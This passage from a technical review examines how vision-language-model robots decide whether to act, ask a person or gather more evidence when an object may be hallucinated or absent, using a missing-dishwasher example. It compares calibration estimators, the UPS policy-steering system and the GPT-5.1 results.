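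A second check adds less protection when it repeats the detector's errors. Suppose a detector wrongly reports a dishwasher in 5 of 100 kitchens, and a second check is also wrong in 5 of 100. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1 of 400 kitchens. If the second check repeats 80 percent of the detector's errors, both are wrong in 16 of 400. The second check is right 95 percent of the time in either case, so its accuracy alone doesn't show how much protection it adds. To find out, a designer has to run both on scenes with known contents and count how many of the detector's errors the second check repeats.

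### Making a check independent

A check is useful only if it gives different evidence when the object isn't there. A new viewpoint can help if the mistake came from glare, a bad angle or something in the way. It helps less if the model takes any steel panel between kitchen counters for a dishwasher, because the same model interprets the new image. Waiting briefly and photographing the same spot again, which Bhatt and colleagues allow, changes very little.

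How the viewpoint is chosen also matters. Oloo and colleagues compared viewpoints suggested by Gemini with a fixed tour around the object, which took 4.35 views on average. Gemini's suggestions took fewer views, but the robot relies on Gemini's uncertainty to decide whether to move at all. A fixed tour takes longer but doesn't depend on that uncertainty.

Depth cameras measure distance, so they can show that a supposed dishwasher is a bare wall or a picture. They are less help with the cabinet, since a closed cabinet and a closed dishwasher both have flat fronts. The robot of Oloo and colleagues uses depth to locate objects and determine which ones are on or inside others, but it identifies them from images, so it can give an object an accurate position and the wrong label.

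The robot could settle this by touch, pulling the door before it picks up the knives. If it finds shelves, the dishwasher isn't there. The check still has to be written so that it doesn't assume a dishwasher. Asked "Is the dishwasher open?", a model might well say yes to an open cabinet, whereas "What is behind this door?" leaves room for a different answer. Oloo and colleagues mention handling objects to see them better as a direction for later work.

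A different model can help even if it uses the same image, as the separate detector in LAP did when LLaVA listed objects that weren't there. It helps less if both models share the prior that kitchens have dishwashers.

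## Two 2026 systems that choose between acting, asking and gathering evidence

A second model may share the first one's bias toward detecting dishwashers in kitchens, but a record of the first model's past mistakes isn't subject to that bias. If a vision-language model has often mistaken steel cabinets for dishwashers in human-labelled images, a robot can look up those cases and distrust the model's next report of a dishwasher, even when the model's confidence is high.

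In *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a record of this kind for a robot that picks out objects on request. Visual grounding means matching a phrase, such as "pass me the nitro", to a region of a camera image. They argue that a probability read from the model, a confidence it states in words and the agreement among its samples all come from the same parameters as the answer, so all three can share the answer's bias.

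### Confidence from a record of past answers

The estimator works outside the vision-language model and needs only its answers:

1. An object detector proposes regions of the image that might hold the target.
2. The vision-language model answers yes or no for each region, depending on whether it matches the phrase.
3. For each region, the estimator searches a calibration set of pictures and phrases for which people have marked the right region. The set also holds the model's own answers to these cases.
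4. The estimator weights each stored case by its similarity to the new one and works out how often a "yes" was right.

The weight of a stored case is

weight = exp(−10 × d₁) × exp(−10 × d₂) × exp(−10 × d₃)

where d₁ is the distance between the two phrases, d₂ a distance that spans words and pictures, and d₃ the distance between the pictures. Three ready-made models supply the distances. A distance of 0 means identical. A case at a distance of 0.1 on all three gets a weight of 0.05, so it takes 20 of them to count as much as one exact match.

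Suppose the model says that the steel-fronted cabinet is the dishwasher, and the weighted cases near this one add up to 4 true matches and 6 false ones. The model said yes to all 4 true matches and to 3 of the 6 false ones. By Bayes' rule,

P(match | yes) = (1 × 0.4) / (1 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.57

This calculation does not use the model's own confidence. The estimator could therefore catch self-consistent errors, which repeated sampling misses, as long as the calibration set contains similar errors. Zhang and colleagues also use the calibration set to fit a final correction, so that a score of 0.7 means about a 70 percent chance of being correct.

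The estimator also splits its uncertainty into two parts. One is large when there are many similar cases and the model was often wrong in them. The other is large when there are few similar cases, which indicates that the scene is unfamiliar.

On labelled photographs, the estimator made the scores much better at separating right regions from wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues measured this with AUPRC, which is similar to AUROC but better suited to cases where one kind of answer is rare. On two test sets of photographs made for robotics, AUPRC for Molmo, an open vision-language model, rose from 44.4 to 66.6 and from 49.4 to 67.1. The share of phrases matched to the right object rose less, from 66.9 to 69.1 percent and from 66.9 to 71.3 percent.

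Repeated sampling was still competitive. On everyday photographs, querying Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL on three altered copies of each picture gave an AUPRC of 87.9, compared with 86.0 for the estimator, which needs only one query. Combining the estimator with five altered copies gave 92.3. The two signals evidently carry partly different information, so using both is helpful for a robot that faces errors that vary between samples as well as errors that repeat.

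The estimator's performance depends on its record. When Zhang and colleagues used robotics photographs as the record for everyday ones, the gain in AUPRC disappeared on one test set, and the share of right matches fell from 78.3 to 77.5 percent. They describe this as a safe floor, because the result was about as good as having no estimator. When the record has no similar cases, the estimate moves back towards the model's own answer, so a confident mistake in a kitchen unlike any in the record would get little correction.

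### When the robot grasps, asks or clears the way

The robot can ask an open question ("What color is it?"), ask the person to confirm one object, grasp an object as a target, or remove an object that is in the way. One version of the system looks up to three steps ahead and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Grasping a target earns 5 points, while grasping the wrong object or removing a target loses 5. Removing an object that blocks k possible targets earns 3k points, removing one that is neither a target nor in the way loses 1, and asking either kind of question loses 2.

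These numbers determine how sure the robot must be before it acts without asking. Take a single unblocked object that matches with probability p, and a person who always answers correctly:

- grasping at once is worth 5p − 5(1 − p), or 10p − 5
- asking for confirmation first is worth 5p − 2
- leaving the object alone is worth 0

The robot should ask only when p is between 0.4 and 0.6. At 0.57 it asks about the false dishwasher, and at 0.65 it goes ahead, although it will be wrong in 35 of 100 such cases. If a wrong action loses c points instead of 5, the upper limit becomes 1 − 2/c, so setting c to 40 for a robot holding knives would make it ask up to a probability of 0.95.

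Clearing an obstacle can earn points while asking a question always loses them, so the robot tends to uncover hidden objects before asking questions. Zhang and colleagues also do not let it ask for confirmation of a blocked object, since neither the camera nor the person's answer can be trusted until the object is in view.

After each grasp or removal, the robot takes a new picture and averages the new estimate with the old one. Averaging repeated readings of 0.8 cannot raise the estimate above 0.8, so this avoids a problem in Azran and colleagues' system, where repeated readings from the same mistaken model make the robot more and more certain.

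In a simulated test without physical actions, Zhang and colleagues compared ways of choosing which objects to ask about. Asking in order of the vision-language model's stated confidence was hardly better than asking at random. They also adapted KnowNo to use this stated confidence. Its list of five candidates often had to be filled with random objects because the model had given all the others zero confidence. The random additions helped because some were targets that the model had wrongly scored zero.

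### GPT-5.1 on the same robot

The main test used a Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm and a camera on its head, at a table with everyday objects. Five scenes had scattered objects and five had piled objects, with seven objects in each scene, which gave 70 trials per method. The instructions were deliberately loose, such as "pick all medical objects", and the robot had to continue until no plausible target remained. The calibration record came entirely from public photo collections, with no photos of the robot's own table. A person answered the robot's questions, and Zhang and colleagues assumed the answers were right.

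They compared three versions of their system with two that left decisions to OpenAI's GPT-5.1. In one, GPT-5.1 received the camera image and chose every action. In the other, called Grounded GPT-5.1, the system's own perception software found the objects and handled the grasping, but GPT-5.1 decided what to pick up and when to ask, without the estimator's probabilities. The table counts failures by cause.

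| Who decides | Wrong object matched | Detector error | Grasping error | Object was blocked | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimator with look-ahead, questions by Qwen | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Estimator with a simple threshold, questions by Qwen | 9 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Estimator with a simple threshold, questions by GPT-5.1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 26 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 29 |
| Grounded GPT-5.1 | 28 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 31 |

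If each failure corresponds to one failed trial, GPT-5.1 succeeded in about 59 percent of trials alone and 56 percent with the better perception, while the three versions with the estimator succeeded in 84 to 97 percent. The paper's statistical test treats the 70 trials as independent, but seven objects share each scene and instruction, so one misreading of "medical" could cause several failures. The gap is wide enough that it would probably remain statistically significant under a stricter test.

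Looking ahead made almost no difference, with 10 failures against 11. The choice of question writer mattered more. GPT-5.1 wrote the questions in the version with only 2 failures, so it could ask useful questions when an external rule decided when to ask. It did much worse when it also had to decide whether to ask.

### Better perception did not help GPT-5.1

Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.1 failed mainly because it committed to an action too early, rather than because of poor perception. In one example, GPT-5.1 acted on assumptions about what the instruction meant, while their system gathered information first.

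This is a reason not to rely on a grounding check alone, because a planner can receive a correct account of what is on the table and still pick the wrong thing without asking. HEAL found something similar in text, where planners kept using absent objects after feedback had named them.

The experiment provides less evidence about missing objects because the perception software gave GPT-5.1 candidates to choose from but could not overrule its choice. The experiment had no check like LAP's list score, which sets the score of an impossible option to 0 whatever the planner prefers. Perception also had little room to improve, because GPT-5.1 without the extra software had only one failure from detection and two from blocked objects.

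An existence check would also miss most of the errors, in which GPT-5.1 picked up real objects that the person didn't want. If a robot mistakes hairspray for disinfectant, a check for hairspray on the table will find it. Loose requests for several objects are similar to the ambiguous instructions KnowNo was built to handle, so it makes sense that timely questions fixed most of the failures.

The published prompt may also explain some of the premature picking by Grounded GPT-5.1. It instructs the model to end the task if it is sure there is no target, but the worked example headed "NO TARGET exists" ends with the robot picking up an object. This looks like a copying mistake. If the robot ran with the same prompt, the example taught GPT-5.1 the behavior it was then penalized for.

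### Zhang and colleagues' robot and a missing dishwasher

Zhang and colleagues report no scene in which nothing matched the instruction from the start. The closest case came at the end of each scene, when the robot had collected every medical object and had to leave the rest alone. This tests whether the robot can tell that no target is left, but by then it had seen real targets and often had a person's answers to use. The photograph tests don't cover a missing target either, because they measure how often a method finds the marked target, so every phrase has a target.

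If the vision-language model correctly gave every object in the kitchen a low probability of being a dishwasher, the system's response would depend on its rule for asking. One version tests each object separately and asks only about unclear ones, so it would probably find no match and ask nothing. Another always asks about the five highest-ranked objects in turn, so it might ask whether the sink is the dishwasher. Neither version would tell the person that the kitchen has no dishwasher.

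If the model confidently mistook the steel cabinet for a dishwasher, the estimate would depend on the calibration set. People wrote the phrases in that set to describe things they could see, so phrases containing "dishwasher" would come from pictures that contain one. The nearest stored cases would then mostly be real dishwashers that the model had identified correctly, and the estimate would support the mistake. Adding pictures of kitchens without dishwashers, paired with requests for a dishwasher, would supply the missing cases. This seems practical, since Zhang and colleagues found that about 1,000 images were enough for a useful estimate in their tests.

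In an unfamiliar kitchen, the second part of the estimate would be larger, because it grows when there are few similar cases. But the formulas that choose the robot's actions use only the probability, so this increase would not make the robot ask a question.

In a demonstration outside the main test, when the robot was unsure about an object, it picked the object up, held it in front of the camera and had a vision-language model check it. It asked a person only if it was still unsure. This works for a bottle of disinfectant but not for a dishwasher, which a robot can't pick up, though it could open the door.

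### Judging movements before the robot makes them

Zhang and colleagues' robot has to work out which object a person means. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, from Carnegie Mellon University, adds the question of whether the robot can carry out the task at all. It concerns robots with a control policy, a neural network that has learned from demonstrations to turn camera images into movements. The same policy can produce different movements from the same starting point, so a verifier, here a vision-language model, can pick the one that suits the instruction. The system, called UPS (Uncertainty-aware Policy Steering), does this in five steps:

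1. The policy proposes ten movement sequences.
2. A world model, a network that predicts future camera images, shows where each sequence would lead.
3. Google's Gemini describes each predicted outcome in a sentence, such as "The robot inserts the block into the back right hole." The system merges sentences with the same meaning and adds "none of the above".
4. A second Gemini model, the verifier, gives each sentence a probability of being what the person asked for.
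5. Every sentence above a calibrated threshold enters the prediction set.

Asked for these probabilities directly, the verifier was overconfident. UPS corrects this in two stages, first by changing how it asks and then with conformal prediction. In the first stage, the verifier lists what the person might have meant, gives each meaning a probability, and scores the sentences separately under each one. The final score is

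P(sentence | instruction) = Σ P(sentence | meaning) × P(meaning | instruction)

Suppose someone says "put the block in my dominant-hand side hole", and all ten proposed movements put it in the right hole. A verifier that scores the sentences directly strongly favours the right hole, because none of the movements uses the left one. Suppose the verifier instead considers both meanings, giving 0.6 to "the person is right-handed" and 0.4 to "left-handed". If the person is right-handed, the right hole gets 0.95 and "none of the above" gets 0.05. If the person is left-handed, these scores swap. The right hole's total is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59, and the total for "none of the above" is 0.41. If both pass the threshold, the robot asks.

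The second stage follows KnowNo's method for multi-step tasks, except that when several options are acceptable, UPS calibrates on the one with the lowest score instead of the highest, so the set should contain all of them. For example, if either bin would satisfy "put the cup in a bin", KnowNo's set can contain only the left bin, in which case the robot acts. UPS aims to include both bins, so the robot asks which one the person wants.

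The researchers also tried the probabilities that the model assigns to the option letters, which KnowNo uses. These often favoured certain options. With them, the prediction sets for ambiguous instructions often left out a right answer when the verifier scored the sentences directly or after reasoning step by step. Scoring by possible meanings still worked well in the cup task, though less well than with probabilities that the verifier stated itself. With stated probabilities, step-by-step reasoning often led the verifier to treat clear instructions as ambiguous, so it asked about almost every task.

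### Three responses

UPS chooses its response by what the prediction set contains:

| Prediction set | What it indicates | Response |
|---|---|---|
| One movement | The task is clear and the policy can do it | The robot carries out the movement until the next check |
| Two or more options | The task is unclear | The robot asks a question, rewrites the instruction with the answer and checks again |
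| Only "none of the above" | The policy can't do the task | The robot starts one of the movements and a person corrects it by remote control |

In the last case, the person's corrections also become training data. UPS trains a small extra network on the difference between what the person did and what the policy would have done. It later adds the network's output to half of the proposed movements and leaves the other half unchanged so that the robot doesn't lose what it could already do.

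UPS separates two kinds of help, a spoken answer and a person steering the arm, because an answer takes a few seconds while steering takes much more work. KnowNo has no counterpart to the second kind because it assumes that the robot can carry out whichever step is chosen.

The three rules don't cover an empty prediction set. In most ambiguous calibration scenarios, each of the two right answers had a probability of 0.3 to 0.5, so the threshold is somewhere in that range. Four equally likely options would each have a probability of 0.25, which is below the threshold, and the set would be empty. LAP has the same gap. A team that builds on UPS should decide what the robot does when the set is empty.

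### Results on a cup, a block and a nut

The researchers tested UPS in a simulated task of placing a square nut on a peg and in two real tasks with a robot arm. In the real tasks, the arm put a cup into one of two bins, marked "clean" and "dirty", or a block into one of two holes. Each task had 80 calibration scenarios and 40 test scenarios, half of them with clear instructions ("the cup should end up in the left bin") and half with ambiguous ones ("just put the cup away"). The target was 85 percent. The table gives success rates for the two real tasks. Each rate comes from 20 trials, so one trial changes it by 5 percentage points.

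| Method | Cup, clear | Cup, ambiguous | Block, clear | Block, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 35 | 35 | 30 | 30 |
| With an uncalibrated verifier | 80 | 50 | 65 | 40 |
| With a calibrated verifier and questions | 85 | 65 | 70 | 55 |
| The same after retraining | 90 | 80 | 75 | 70 |

On clear instructions, most of the improvement came from choosing among ten movements. Calibration added only one successful trial in each real task, and in simulation it reduced successes by one, from 65 to 60 percent. On ambiguous instructions, calibration and questions together added three successful trials in each real task.

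In the 20 ambiguous cup trials, the uncalibrated verifier chose a wrong movement 8 times. The calibrated one did so twice and rightly called for help in 5 other trials. After retraining, the robot never called for help, succeeded in 16 trials and failed silently in 4. Retraining thus let it finish tasks that used to need a person, but also doubled the number of wrong movements carried out without warning. With so few trials, a difference of two could be chance.

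Final success averaged 85 percent for the cup, 72.5 percent for the block and 67.5 percent in simulation. The researchers attribute the two lower rates to the world model's difficulty in predicting precise contact between objects.

UPS was compared with two standard ways of collecting corrections. In one, a person watched the robot constantly and stepped in at will, and in the other, the robot called for help whenever several copies of its policy disagreed about the movement. In the cup task, people had to act during 6 percent of time steps with UPS, 10 percent with constant watching and 16 percent with the disagreement rule. The UPS figure slightly understates the human effort, because a whole question and answer counts as one time step.

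### A clear task, a confident verifier and no dishwasher

No trial of UPS involved an absent object. The published instructions mention a cup and bins, a block and holes, or a nut and a peg, and all of these were in the scene. In the "none of the above" scenarios, the object was present, but the policy proposed no suitable movement. At the placing stage, this happened in 10 of the 40 clear calibration scenarios for the cup and 9 of 40 in simulation.

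In all but three of the clear and impossible scenarios, the verifier gave the right answer more than half of the probability. The calibration would have tolerated much worse, because with 80 scenarios and a target of 85 percent, the basic formula sets the threshold at the 69th score and allows 11 scenarios to fail. If the verifier had been confidently wrong in all nine impossible scenarios in simulation, the threshold would still have come from an ordinary ambiguous one. As in the worked example with the missing dishwasher, the good behaviour comes from the verifier's scores, and the guarantee doesn't require it.

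Suppose UPS works correctly in the kitchen without a dishwasher, and only "none of the above" passes. The robot would still respond wrongly. It would start one of its proposed movements with the knives in its gripper and call a person to steer it towards a dishwasher that isn't there. The person's corrections would then go into its training data. UPS would need separate options for "the policy can't do this" and "nobody could do this here", and the second would need to send the person a plain message.

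A confident false match would be worse, because little in UPS could contradict it. The paper assumes that the predicted images always match what would happen and that the sentences describe them correctly and completely. The verifier's prompt also tells the model to assume that every outcome is exactly as described. If the world model shows knives going into a dishwasher because that happened in its training videos, Gemini will describe that outcome, the verifier will find that it matches the instruction, and the robot will act. The coverage guarantee would still hold, but only relative to the sentences, much as KnowNo's holds relative to its scene description.

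The world model might help here if its predictions were accurate. It would then show a cabinet door opening onto shelves, and no sentence about a dishwasher would follow. But it was trained for the cup task on 350 recordings in which both bins were always on the table, so it had no examples of a missing bin to learn from.

### Asking the person or looking at the room

UPS gets help only from people. Zhang and colleagues' robot can uncover hidden objects by removing what is in the way, but neither system has an action for moving a camera or opening a door to settle a doubt. Two other systems from 2026 treat the choice between asking and looking in opposite ways.

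The drone planner in *Knowing When to Ask* finds candidate routes, identifies which uncertain obstacles would have to be passable for each, and asks a person only about those that affect the choice of route. Each interaction carries a fixed penalty, plus a smaller one for each object the person has to judge. Suppose these penalties are 2 and 1, and the direct route crosses a fire that is 90 percent likely to block it and a net that is 50 percent likely to. Asking about both at once gives a penalty of 4. Asking about one first gives a penalty of 3, and a second question adds another 3 only if the first obstacle is passable. The average is therefore 4.5 when the planner starts with the net and 3.3 when it starts with the fire. In the experiments, this method reduced the interaction penalty by 51.9 percent while still completing every task.

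Under this rule, a robot asks when its plan depends on the answer. The drone keeps asking until only one route is left, so it would ask about an obstacle even if it were 97 percent sure, as long as the route depended on it. A kitchen robot with the same rule would ask about a doubtful dishwasher, because the whole plan depends on it. But the list of doubtful objects comes from the perception system, so it never includes an object that the system records as certain.

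*Actively Resolving Contextual Uncertainty for Underspecified Tasks in Natural Language* (Ravichandran, Diller and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot dog that gathers evidence when its instructions leave something unclear. Told to find the barrel with the hazardous content, it searched its map for barrels and found three candidates. Up close, it saw that one was not a barrel. The other two were under tarps, so it pulled the tarps off, read the signs and identified the dangerous one. Over 15 tasks in three real places, its success rate came within 7 percentage points of an ideal planner's and was more than four times that of a language-model planner that got no feedback from the scene.

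The false barrel is the closest thing in these four systems to a hallucinated dishwasher. The robot caught it because the language model that plans its actions keeps separate lists of confirmed and unconfirmed objects. A match in the map starts out as unconfirmed, whatever its score, and closer inspection can move it to a list of ruled-out objects. But the language model chooses the next action, so it can skip the inspection, and the same kind of model judges the closer view.

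Ravichandran and colleagues assume that the robot can see the information it needs once it reaches the right place, possibly after moving something. The robot can look to see whether a kitchen has a dishwasher, which the person may have got wrong, but looking won't tell it which of two bowls the person wants. Searching is also risky when the object is absent. If a search for "red backpack" finds nothing, the robot may widen it to "backpack" and then to "bag". This is sensible when the map is vague, but in a room without a backpack, the wider search can lead the robot to somebody else's bag.
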